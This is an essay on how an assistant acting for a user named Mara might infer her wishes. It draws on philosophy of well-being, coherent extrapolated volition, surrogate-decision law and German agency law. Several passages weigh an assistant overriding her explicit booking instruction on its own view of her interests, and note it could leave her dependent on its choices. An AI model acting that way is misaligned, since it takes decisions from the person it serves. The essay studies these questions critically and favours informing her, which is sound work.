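On a full-information account, what is good for a person is whatever an improved version of her would desire. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how one improvement leads to the next. Not everything a person desires is good for her, since she may desire a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The improved version therefore knows about the drug and the alternatives, and is able to understand what she knows. Even that may be too little, because someone can know all about two films without knowing what watching them would be like for her. So the improved version has also experienced every life open to the actual person. Finally, she is instrumentally rational, meaning that she reasons without error about how to achieve her ends.

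A fully informed Mara would know about the email and her sister, and also how the meeting would go and how tired she would be by Friday. She might buy both tickets, or she might skip the meeting because she would know that nothing would come of it, and the assistant can't find out which.

Even an assistant that could find out would face what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. We try to discover what someone wants by imagining her in a different condition, but being in that condition can change what she wants. The fully informed Mara doesn't want a message about the meeting because she already knows it has moved, but the actual Mara needs that message more than she needs any ticket. The one-fact question has the same defect, since a Mara who has read the email doesn't need to be told what it says. An agent that asks only what she would want if she knew can therefore overlook that telling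 her is the most useful thing it could do.

The improved person may also want things that would not benefit the actual one. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem is very little evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well.

### What her better-placed self would advise

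Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want, or to seek, if he were in that self's circumstances, rather than what the informed version wants for himself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes the account as designed to avoid the conditional fallacy.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this, and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless.

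Mara's better-placed self would probably first advise her to read her email. Neither of the earlier questions could produce that answer. The assistant doesn't have the facts that determine whether this adviser would then recommend one trip, two trips or a week at home.

Railton uses the adviser to explain what it is for something to be good for a person, and doesn't suggest that other people may act on the advice without asking. The example doesn't show that a friend whom Lonnie sends out for milk may come back with water. Railton is also explicit that the adviser's wishes don't make anything good for Lonnie. Facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings do that, and they explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend clear liquids. Railton compares the adviser to someone who knows all the relevant physics and therefore gives the right probability that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate.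 That person's judgement doesn't determine the probability. Similarly, the adviser's agreement is a sign that something is good for Lonnie but doesn't help make it good, which is the Transitivity Argument's claim about hypothetical consent in general.

Connie Rosati raised two objections to full-information accounts in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. The first is that the adviser may care about things the actual person doesn't. For example, if a person without empathy freely points out her friends' faults, her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them. But the person may be unmoved by what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would like her to.

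Rosati's second objection is that no such adviser could exist. Suppose the choice is between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. You already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either one fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that it would have no settled character from which to prefer one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. In Shemmer's summary of their shared argument, a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time.

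Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Norlin adds that both objections apply only to accounts on which the adviser knows everything, so they might not apply to an adviser who knew only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997) answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting those ideals among her motives. These replies are enough for a choice between trains, because nobody needs to have lived every possible life to make it. They would be less reassuring if the assistant were deciding whether Mara should put her career or her sister first.

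Shemmer also objects that what an adviser wants for his actual self need not be good for that self, and this objection bears more directly on acting for other people. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbour. Likewise, an adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, which would show only that he perversely wants his actual self to suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

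Shemmer's own proposal is to allow only advice that someone could justify to the actual person, or at least to somebody that person has good reason to trust. Suppose a man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self would like the actual self to convert too but can't give him a reason to, so the wish doesn't count. Shemmer concludes that the restricted account no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being. That is a serious fault in a theory of well-being, but a less serious one in a rule for assistants, which have good reason to avoid doing things they could never justify to the person they work for.

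### What she will approve of afterwards

The assistant can predict what the real Mara will say next week instead of imagining a better-informed Mara now. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the poker game) considers this kind of question about children. He describes a parent who restricts a child as betting that the child will later see that the restriction was wise. He calls this later agreement "future-oriented consent" and treats it as a moral limit on what parents may do.

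In Mara's case, the question is which ticket she will be glad to have had, and the answer depends on what happens after the assistant buys it. Mara will be pleased with Thursday if her sister cancels, but not if her sister cooks lunch on Tuesday and waits. The assistant has to predict these events as well as how Mara will feel about them.

The main objection is that an intervention can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Suppose the assistant books Thursday, the meeting goes well, and Mara is delighted. If it had booked Tuesday, she might have made up an old quarrel with her sister and been delighted with that instead. She would approve of either choice once the assistant had made it, so her approval is no reason to prefer one over the other. An assistant that overrides her often enough might also leave her so out of practice at planning that she is grateful for every decision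 it makes.

A possible reply, drawn from Yudkowsky's description of Fred, is that approval counts only when the person would have regretted the alternative. Fred would be satisfied with box B and would regret getting box A. Under this rule, Mara's delight at the successful meeting no longer justifies the Thursday ticket, because she would have been just as happy with Tuesday. A dependent Mara's gratitude doesn't count either if she would have been content to keep planning for herself.

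The answer to this stricter test still depends too much on luck. Dworkin describes a driver who refuses to fasten his seat belt because he finds it inconvenient. After a serious accident, he would admit that the inconvenience wasn't so bad. But if he never has an accident, he may not regret forty years without a seat belt. His later opinion depends on whether he crashes, which nobody can know when he sets off.

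Dworkin thinks Odysseus's crew have a stronger justification than a parent who can only predict that the child will be grateful. Odysseus orders the crew to tie him to the mast and to refuse any later order to release him, because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to go to them. When the crew ignore his pleas, they are acting on his earlier instructions.

### What she would want if she had grown

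Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, involves a much larger change. It is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky intended it for an AI that would act on behalf of all humanity, and only where these wishes agreed. But most of these changes can also be imagined for one person.

Mara would buy both tickets if she knew more. If she thought faster, she might realise that her sister is free for lunch on Thursday and that one ticket is enough. If she were more the person she wishes she were, she might drop the meeting instead of fitting her sister around it. Yudkowsky jokes that someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if they were nicer, predictably move to Australia. Imagining a nicer Mara could likewise lead to an answer far removed from the choice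 of tickets, such as moving to Leeds.

Yudkowsky measures how far such an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, she would agree only after a long education and a lot of argument. At a long distance, she would find the wish attributed to her incomprehensible. Lunch on Thursday is a short distance from Mara's instruction, and moving to Leeds is considerably further.

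The more the hypothetical person differs from the actual one, the less clear it is whose wish the agent would be following. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education before he could say how to design one, and different possible futures would produce Freds who wrote different designs. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of them.

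The proposal deals with this by giving distant wishes much more power to prevent things than to cause them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our extrapolated selves in the very distant future would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand now. Yudkowsky thinks this may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If a person's wishes prove too unpredictable or contradictory, a newly built AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

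Yudkowsky sets a stricter rule for people who help their friends. They should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to an AI as powerful as a genie, and thinks that giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway is hardly better than shooting him. An assistant that buys train tickets has roughly the powers of a friend, so the rule for friends seems to suit it better.

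### Why the question may have no single answer

Even after an agent chooses one of these questions, the question may have no definite answer. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, describe this problem in substituted judgment, where a surrogate asks what an incompetent patient would decide if competent. The standard doesn't specify how competent the surrogate should imagine the patient to be, or what outlook and circumstances to imagine for her when she decides.

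These details can change the decision. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, lists several ways to fill them in. The surrogate could imagine the patient as she was when last competent, or when she was most capable. The surrogate could also ask what would have been characteristic of her, or what she would have decided under favourable conditions, such as being well informed and having thought the matter through. A woman who was bold at forty but frightened in the month before she lost competence might accept an operation if imagined at forty and refuse it if imagined in that last month. Even a surrogate who knew everything about her might not know which version to use.

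Mara is competent, but asking what she would want if she had read the email raises the same problem. She might have read it at breakfast, with time to remember her sister and buy a second ticket. Or she might have read it between two interviews, replied "make it Thursday" without thinking, and remembered her sister only that evening. She has read the email in both cases, so the assistant can't choose between them without first deciding how she came to read it and how much time she had to think.

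Railton anticipates a similar worry about the adviser and suggests that small changes of belief may add up to a large one. We can say fairly definitely what Lonnie would want if he learned what milk would do to him. If we can say the same about each further belief, we may be able to reach Lonnie-Plus one step at a time. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, which he calls "a big 'if'". The order can matter, as when someone hears a friend's side of a quarrel first and then never listens properly to the other side. With more steps, there are more chances for this to happen.

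Some philosophers have tried to fix the question with the logic of possible worlds, which evaluates "if she had been competent" by considering imagined situations in which she is. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, object that such fixes neglect the moral point of substituted judgment. We have to know why we are consulting the patient to know which imagined version of her to consult. Enoch's test for idealising similarly depends on why the real response matters.

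Broström proposes that the reason is respect for the patient. On this view, a surrogate shows respect by trying to see the decision from the patient's point of view and interpreting that point of view charitably. Some ways of imagining the patient would be disrespectful, but the surrogate doesn't need an exact specification of how to do it, and a sincere but mistaken judgement ultimately does the patient no harm. This may be convincing in a hospital, but it is less so for Mara, who would presumably rather get the right tickets than the wrong ones chosen respectfully.

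### When a wish becomes a judgement about her good

The more an agent improves the person it imagines, the more its account of her wishes seems to become an account of what is good for her. Railton openly uses his imagined adviser, Lonnie-Plus, to explain what is good for Lonnie. Since nobody can consult Lonnie-Plus, anyone who wants to know what he would advise has to work out what would be good for Lonnie and attribute the conclusion to him. An assistant that says "a fully rational Mara would take Thursday off" may be doing the same with its own view that Mara needs a rest. That view is about her interests, which are the concern of the best interests standard in guardianship law.

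Some philosophers have argued that interfering with people who are less than fully rational doesn't really oppose their will, because it only does what they would do if they were rational. Dworkin sees no gain in disguising interference this way, and notes that disagreements about what rational people would accept may really be disagreements about values.

In an example Dworkin borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a man believes he will float upwards if he jumps out of a window. Most people would hold him back, because he doesn't want to be hurt and is wrong about what will happen. Another of Dworkin's examples is a driver who knows the statistics and the injuries but goes without a seat belt because he gives enormous weight to a small inconvenience. Dworkin is inclined to call this irrational, but observes that we are more reluctant to allow interference when the disagreement is about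 values. Correcting the first man's belief leaves his aims unchanged, while correcting the driver's weighting replaces part of what he cares about with what someone else thinks he should care about.

This suggests that an inferred wish remains recognisably the principal's own only if the agent's changes are small and factual. That is a good rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. A single fact can change a person a great deal. If Mara learned that her sister had been lying to her for years, she might stop wanting to see her, and an assistant that predicted this would be predicting a new attitude rather than applying her existing one to a new date.

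A wish can also remain a person's own when the hypothetical changes something other than her knowledge of the facts. One of Dworkin's smokers knows all the facts and wants to stop, but lacks the willpower. Imagining him with more willpower doesn't impose anyone else's values on him, because he already wants to stop. Enoch's patient with a fear of needles is similar, since he would be glad to lose the fear that makes him refuse. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* generalises the idea by requiring that people's wishes be extrapolated only in ways they would want.

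So whether the person would see a change as correcting her own mistake matters more than how large or how factual the change is. Adding missing facts usually passes this test, because hardly anyone wants to act on an outdated email. Changing what she cares about passes only if she already disowns the attitude the agent removes, and an agent that sees little more than her inbox will rarely know whether she does.

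Another advantage of small factual changes is that the agent can often make them in reality. The assistant can tell Mara that the meeting has moved, and then it no longer has to imagine what she would want if she knew. It can't consult her ideal adviser, or the Mara who has grown into the person she wishes she were.

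## How do guardianship and medical law choose between a person's wishes and their interests?

Giving someone a missing fact helps only if they can understand it and respond. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital cannot make their own choices when key medical decisions arise. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that in American intensive care units, at least 70 per cent of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and only about 5 per cent of the patients can make that decision themselves. Someone else has to decide for the rest, and judges have been working out for two centuries what that decision-maker should aim for.

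### The two standards and their order

The surrogate who decides may be a relative, a guardian or a judge. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide substituted judgment into two parts. The first is the "counterfactual question" of what the person would have decided in the present circumstances if she had been able to. The second is the normative claim that the right choice is the one she would have made. A surrogate could be certain what she would have chosen and still doubt that it is the right choice.

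Funer and Hempeler describe a patient's best interests in terms of what a reasonable person would prefer in her circumstances. Her own preferences can count under both the best interests and substituted judgment standards. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that a surrogate using substituted judgment looks for the patient's preference in order to follow it, while one using best interests may treat that preference as strong evidence of her well-being, or as part of her well-being.

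The standards can still conflict. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian develops dementia, forgets her reasons and begins to enjoy the ham at lunch. Substituted judgment probably rules out the ham, because she would have refused it. Under best interests, the decision-maker has to weigh her old conviction against her present pleasure.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock set out the usual order in *Deciding for Others* (1989), and much of Western medical law follows something like it.

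1. If the person left instructions that cover the case, the surrogate follows them.
2. If she did not, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, drawing on her values, past choices and remarks.
3. If she was never able to decide, or nobody knows enough about her, the surrogate uses best interests.

People who accept this order can disagree about why instructions come first. On the orthodox legal view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes it, an advance directive aids substituted judgment because it is good evidence of what the patient would want. Buchanan and Brock think this is a mistake, because a directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one is making a decision, much as someone who signs a will is giving away her house and not just reporting who she would like to have it.

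The disagreement affects when someone may depart from an instruction. If the instruction is only evidence of what the person wants, better evidence can outweigh it, such as a perceptive daughter's judgment or an accurate computer model's prediction. But a more accurate prediction of the person's preferences isn't enough to override an instruction that counts as a decision.

### From a rich man's relatives to Karen Quinlan

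Courts first used substituted judgment to decide how to spend an incapacitated person's money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), an English court was managing the estate of a Mr Hinde, whom it had found to be a "lunatic", and a relative asked for support from his surplus income. Hinde had no legal duty to provide it and could no longer choose to. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, held that the court could make such payments because Hinde would probably have made them himself if he had been of sound mind.

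Eldon considered Hinde's wishes and interests together. He supposed that it would be more agreeable to Hinde, and more to his advantage, for his relatives to live respectably than to disgrace him as beggars. Eldon could have guessed the same about any gentleman in Hinde's position. A wrong guess would have done Hinde little harm, since the money was surplus and the court meant to keep the estate intact in case he recovered.

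American judges later applied the doctrine to decisions about people's bodies. In 1969 a Kentucky court relied on it to let surgeons take a kidney from Jerry Strunk, a man with a severe intellectual disability, for his brother Tommy. The New Jersey Supreme Court extended it to the withdrawal of life support in 1976, in *In Re Quinlan*. Karen Quinlan was 22 and in a coma from which doctors did not expect her to recover. Her father asked the court to make him her guardian, with authority to have her respirator removed.

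The judges imagined Karen Quinlan "miraculously lucid for an interval", aware of her condition and that she would soon return to it. They had no doubt that she would then be entitled to refuse the respirator, but they thought her past conversations with friends were too weak as evidence to show whether she would. They reasoned that her right would be no use if nobody could exercise it for her, so they allowed her guardian and family to give their best judgement of what she would choose. Her doctors and a hospital ethics committee first had to agree that she had no reasonable prospect of returning to conscious life. After the respirator was removed, she kept breathing and lived until 1985.

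To support trusting the family's answer, the New Jersey Supreme Court added that the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same for themselves or those closest to them. Relying on what other people would choose comes close to asking what a reasonable person would prefer, which is how Funer and Hempeler describe best interests. The court corrected part of its reasoning in 1985 in *Conroy*, saying it had been wrong to disregard what Karen had told her friends.

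### A man who had never been able to decide

The standard was harder to apply in the Massachusetts case of Joseph Saikewicz. Saikewicz was 67, had lived in institutions since 1923 and had a mental age of under three. He communicated by gestures and grunts and could not tell his carers whether he was in pain. In April 1976 doctors found that he had incurable leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of a remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. Without treatment he would probably die painlessly within weeks or months. His court-appointed lawyer advised that leaving him untreated would be in his best interests.

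A judge ordered that Saikewicz should not have chemotherapy, the state's highest court upheld the order, and he died in September 1976. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, Liacos (1977) explained the higher court's view that people who cannot decide for themselves have the same right to refuse treatment as people who can. A court should exercise that right for them by making the decision they would make if they were competent, while taking into account their actual present and future incompetence.

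So the court had to imagine a Saikewicz who understood chemotherapy well enough to choose, but who knew he wouldn't understand it while undergoing it. This explains how the court could decide against chemotherapy even though the trial judge had found that most patients who are able to choose accept it. Those patients know why they feel sick and what they may gain. Saikewicz would have known only that people he couldn't understand were hurting him, and they might have had to restrain him to treat him.

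This reasoning is humane, but none of it draws on anything Saikewicz thought or wanted. His age, the side effects, the poor odds and his inability to cooperate are all reasons treatment would have been bad for him. The court reached the same conclusion as the lawyer who had advised on best interests, but presented it as what Saikewicz himself would have chosen.

New York's highest court rejected this approach in 1981. John Storar, aged 52, was dying of bladder cancer and had never been able to make decisions. His mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions. The judges thought it unrealistic to ask what he would want if he were competent, which one expert had compared to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. They held that the transfusions should have continued.

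The same judges decided the case of Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, the other way. He had discussed the Quinlan case with his colleagues and said he wouldn't want to be kept alive like that. The trial judge, Robert Meade, had held that only the individual can exercise a right to make up his or her own mind. On this view, the doctors could disconnect Brother Fox's respirator because he had made up his mind while he could. Under the New York approach, nobody has to invent wishes for the patient, but a patient who never expressed any may have to undergo treatment that does him little good.

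Massachusetts kept its own rule that a court must make a substituted judgment before authorising treatments such as antipsychotic drugs. *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), guidance from the Committee for Public Counsel Services, the state's public defence agency, explains that a court may not authorise such treatments merely because they would be in the person's best interests.

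### How much evidence a court may demand

Nancy Cruzan crashed her car in Missouri in January 1983, and her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. This left her in a persistent vegetative state, in which people have reflexes but show no awareness. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. At 25 she had told a housemate, in a fairly serious conversation, that if she were ill or injured she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally".

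The trial court accepted this as a sign of what she would want now. Missouri's Supreme Court called it unreliable and required either the formalities of a living will or "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Missouri's rule by five votes to four in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990).

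The majority argued mainly that a mistaken decision to stop treatment cannot be corrected, whereas a mistaken decision to continue it leaves the patient's situation unchanged and might be corrected later, if new evidence emerges or medicine advances. A state may therefore place the greater risk of error on those who want to end treatment. It may also defer only to the patient's own wishes, and not to her family's view of them, even if the family is as loving as the Cruzans. The majority accepted that the rule might have defeated wishes that Cruzan had but never fully expressed.

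Justice Brennan replied in dissent that wrongly continuing treatment does irreversible harm too. A woman who would have hated to spend years in that condition, with her family watching, can't have those years back. The majority's argument is therefore strongest where waiting does the person little harm, which is debatable in Cruzan's case.

The decision let each state choose whether to require strong proof of a person's wishes, without changing what substituted judgment means. But the amount of proof required can decide a case, because most people mention their wishes about treatment only in conversation. After the ruling, more of Cruzan's friends came forward. A Missouri judge found the evidence sufficient in December 1990, and Cruzan died later that month.

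*Conroy* concerned an 84-year-old nursing-home resident in New Jersey with a feeding tube. The court set three tests for withdrawing the tube from patients like her who were near the end of life, and it required a stronger case from the patient's interests when there was less evidence of her wishes. Clear evidence that she would have refused the tube was enough. If the evidence was weaker but trustworthy, the burdens of her life with treatment also had to clearly outweigh the benefits. If there was no evidence, the burdens had to outweigh the benefits by much more, and her pain had to be so severe that treating her would be inhumane.

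### England: wishes as part of best interests

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. Section 4 lists what the decision-maker has to consider, though it doesn't define best interests. The list includes the person's past and present wishes and feelings (especially anything she wrote while she had capacity), the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and any other factors she would have considered. The Act has no separate stage for substituted judgment.

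This list includes most of what an American surrogate would use for substituted judgment, but nothing on it automatically decides the matter. *Dialysis decisions concerning cognitively impaired adults*, a review of the medical literature, therefore distinguishes best interests under the Act from the ethical principle of the same name. An exception is a written refusal of treatment, which doctors must obey without assessing best interests if it is valid and covers the situation.

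The Supreme Court explained section 4 in *Aintree v James* (2013). David James had been in intensive care for months and depended on a ventilator. His hospital wanted permission to withhold resuscitation and two other treatments if he got worse, and his family objected. The trial judge refused permission, but the Court of Appeal granted it. Some of its judges suggested that the relevant wishes were those of a reasonable patient. Lady Hale, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected this. She said the test is meant to consider matters from this patient's point of view, and that treatment can be worthwhile if it restores a life he would think worth having. The Supreme Court still upheld the Court of Appeal's order, because James's condition had become much worse by the time the Court of Appeal heard the case.

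Lady Hale also said that the patient's wishes need not prevail and that the Act had not introduced substituted judgment. Even a patient with capacity can't insist on every treatment, so correctly predicting that James would have wanted everything possible would not have entitled him to it.

*Briggs v Briggs* (2016) brought the English test much closer to substituted judgment. Paul Briggs was minimally conscious after a brain injury from a motorcycle collision, and his wife asked the court to end his tube feeding. His treating doctor opposed this, and there was evidence that with rehabilitation Briggs might become happy in some ways, though he would remain severely disabled. A judge who considered only his future experiences could easily have decided to continue the feeding. But Mr Justice Charles was sure, from what the family said about Briggs's character and opinions, that he would have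 refused it. He held that when a court can establish with enough certainty what the person would have decided about something so personal, that decision should generally prevail over the strong presumption in favour of preserving life.

English judges have still not adopted a rule that a person's wishes are decisive. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended requiring decision-makers to give those wishes particular weight. Parliament amended the Mental Capacity Act in 2019 without adopting the recommendation.

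### Starting from the person's own decision

The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act of 2017 reverses the English approach. It is a model statute that takes effect only in American states that enact it, as Maine and Washington have. A guardian must make the decision she reasonably believes the adult would make if able, based on the adult's previous and current directions, preferences, opinions, values and actions. She applies the adult's best interests instead only if she can't work out that decision, or if it would unreasonably harm or endanger the adult's welfare or personal or financial interests.

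The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities went further in 2014, in its first general comment on the disability convention. It wants states to replace guardianship with support that helps people make their own decisions. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after significant efforts, the committee wants those around her to act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than on a judgement of her best interests.

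The three approaches would lead to different decisions about a woman with dementia who has always said, and still says, that she would rather fall down her own stairs than live in a care home.

| Approach | Starting point | Her wish to stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act, 2017 | what she would decide if able | the guardian follows it unless the danger is unreasonable |
| Mental Capacity Act, 2005 | her best interests, including her wishes | the decision-maker weighs it against her safety, health and comfort |
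| UN committee, 2014 | her will and preferences | others respect it and help her to live there more safely |

The committee's comment is an influential interpretation of the convention, but it does not bind national courts. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention and still uses a best interests test, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. Ireland has moved closer to the committee's position. Its 2015 capacity law, in force since 2023, requires those who intervene to give effect to the person's will and preferences as far as practicable, and it has no best interests test.

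The committee's formula is difficult to apply when a person's will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that a person's will is her deeper and more lasting commitments, while her preferences are what she is inclined to choose now. Enoch's patient with a fear of needles has a preference against the transfusion but perhaps no deeper commitment against it. Someone who interprets his wishes has to decide whether to follow his will or his preference, and may be tempted to choose whichever seems better for him.

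### Arguments over the two standards

The main argument for substituted judgment is that people who can no longer make decisions still have a claim to live by their own values. If Briggs had strong views about how he should live and die, it seems wrong to decide by other people's values because he was injured. However, a surrogate's prediction is not the patient's own decision. Earp and colleagues, who propose software that predicts patients' choices, accept that respecting autonomy is a matter of degree. Funer and Hempeler point out that even supporters of such software rank a patient's stated instructions above its predictions.

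Alexia Torke, Caleb Alexander and John Lantos argued in 2008 that the moral basis of substituted judgment is unsound. Relatives often predict wrongly, patients' preferences change, and many patients don't want their families to follow those preferences strictly. If a father would rather his children decide together than work out what he would have said, a surrogate who reconstructs his answer goes against his wishes. Torke and colleagues suggest relying on the patient's best interests, within limits the community sets, or paying attention to the patient's life story and individuality instead of trying to predict their decision.

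A defender could answer that substituted judgment should include all the father's wishes, including his wish about how his family should decide. That answers one of the three complaints but makes the surrogate's task harder. Philosophers and clinicians remain divided. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses a critique by the philosopher Daniel Brudney, who doubts that asking what the patient would choose has the moral importance people give it. The paper notes that even commentators who share these doubts are reluctant to stop asking the question.

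The "endorsed life" approach is meant to keep what is attractive in substituted judgment. The surrogate asks which treatment fits the kind of life the patient valued, rather than what the patient would have decided on a particular day. A daughter may not know whether her mother would have agreed to a second operation, but know that her mother cared about living independently and had little interest in living long. The approach avoids some of the indeterminacy that Broström and colleagues found in asking what the patient would have decided. In Enoch's terms, it serves nonalienation, since it aims at a life that matches the person's commitments, but it isn't meant to give her the last say.

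Substituted judgment still relies on the person's past. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) defends it for people with dementia but acknowledges that it can look odd. The decision the earlier person would have made may be a bad one, the present person won't recover and be grateful for it, and some philosophers doubt that the two are the same person. Graham's *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (2020) raises a related objection about patients who seem unresponsive but are aware. Their values may have changed since the injury, so a surrogate who follows the old ones may be overriding the patient's present self. Graham proposes that surrogates consider how the patient is likely to be experiencing life now.

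The best-interests standard addresses that concern directly, and it also works for someone like Saikewicz, whose wishes nobody could know. Critics usually object that it lets other people's idea of a good life replace the patient's own. A doctor who values every extra month may believe she is helping a patient who would have found those months unbearable. The English list of wishes and values is a partial safeguard, but the decision-maker still chooses how much weight to give them.

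Two articles from 2026 suggest that better predictions could improve best interests decisions too. One of them, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues' *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, starts from the objection that prediction software relies on impersonal information, such as what people of the same age and religion tend to choose, which seems a poor way to find out what one individual would decide. The paper argues that even if a strong version of this objection holds, the software could still help make best interests decisions more accurate, consistent and quick, and that intensive care units make many such decisions. This argument fits Quinlan's case well, because what most people would choose was weak evidence about Karen herself, but it is a reasonable place to start when nobody knows more.

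Wilkinson and colleagues reach a similar view about children. They describe a 12-year-old, based on a real British girl, Hannah Jones, who refuses a heart transplant although she will probably die without it. Jones later changed her mind, had the operation and was glad of it at 18. A program that predicted such a change would not be making a substituted judgment in the adult sense, because the predicted preference would belong to a future adult. Wilkinson and colleagues think the prediction could still be one consideration among others when adults judge what is best for the child. It would not carry the authority of a decision the person has made.

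### Principals who can decide for themselves

Mara's assistant can't simply adopt either standard, because both apply to people who are unable to decide. The English Act presumes that adults have capacity and forbids treating a person as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Mara's decision rests on an old date rather than poor judgment, and one message would correct the mistake.

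Section 4 requires a decision-maker to consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity and, if so, when. If the decision can wait until then, that is a strong reason to let the person make it. The assistant might argue that Mara can't decide while she is busy with interviews, so for the afternoon she is like an unconscious patient. The comparison has some merit, since doctors also treat patients who will be awake by evening. But by the reasoning of section 4, the assistant should act during the interviews only if waiting would make Mara lose something she would mind losing.

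The U.S. Supreme Court's comparison of mistakes is easier to apply to an assistant, because it doesn't depend on incapacity. An assistant should need less certainty to reserve a seat that Mara can cancel than to buy one she can't. Justice Brennan's point also applies on a smaller scale, because doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the cheap seats sell out while the assistant waits, Mara can't get them back.

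Even if Mara were unconscious, the usual order would put her instructions ahead of what she would have wanted, and she left an instruction. The assistant could move on to substituted judgment only by showing that "book the 9:10 on Tuesday" no longer applies now that the meeting has moved. A prediction that she would prefer Thursday doesn't show that by itself.

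## When does the law allow a clear instruction to be set aside because circumstances changed?

Mara's assistant needs a rule for when a clear instruction stops binding the person who received it, in order to show that "book the 9:10 on Tuesday" no longer applies. Lawyers have written several such rules, and many rely on a hypothetical question that Aristotle asked about legislation.

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that laws are general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. On such matters, legislators state what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. When an exceptional case arises, whoever applies the law should correct it by supplying "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle calls this correction equity. He attributes the fault to the variety of human affairs, not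 to the legislator.

In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas describes a besieged city with a law that the gates must stay shut. Some of the city's defenders are outside, with the enemy close behind them. Aquinas thinks the people inside should open the gates, because the law exists to protect the city and following it here would do the city great harm. But he says only those in authority may make such exceptions, unless the danger is too sudden to consult them.

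Aristotle's argument doesn't help Mara's assistant much. He defends correcting laws because they are general, but Mara named one train on one day. He also asks what an absent legislator would have said if present, whereas Mara is only in an interview. The German and Swiss codes on agents include both Aristotle's question and a restriction like the one Aquinas added.

### The German rule and the tax adviser

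Section 665 of the German Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, applies to people who have agreed to carry out a task for someone else. An agent may deviate from the principal's instructions when the circumstances entitle him to assume that she would approve if she knew the facts. But he must first tell her what he intends and wait for her decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. Section 675 extends the rule to people who manage someone's affairs for pay.

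Engelmann (1910), in *Zehnter Titel. Auftrag*, a commentary on the code, explains that an agent may depart from an instruction on his own authority only if the principal would likely approve and delay is dangerous, and that the agent has to prove both. If approval is likely but the matter isn't urgent, he may only propose the change and wait a reasonable time for an answer.

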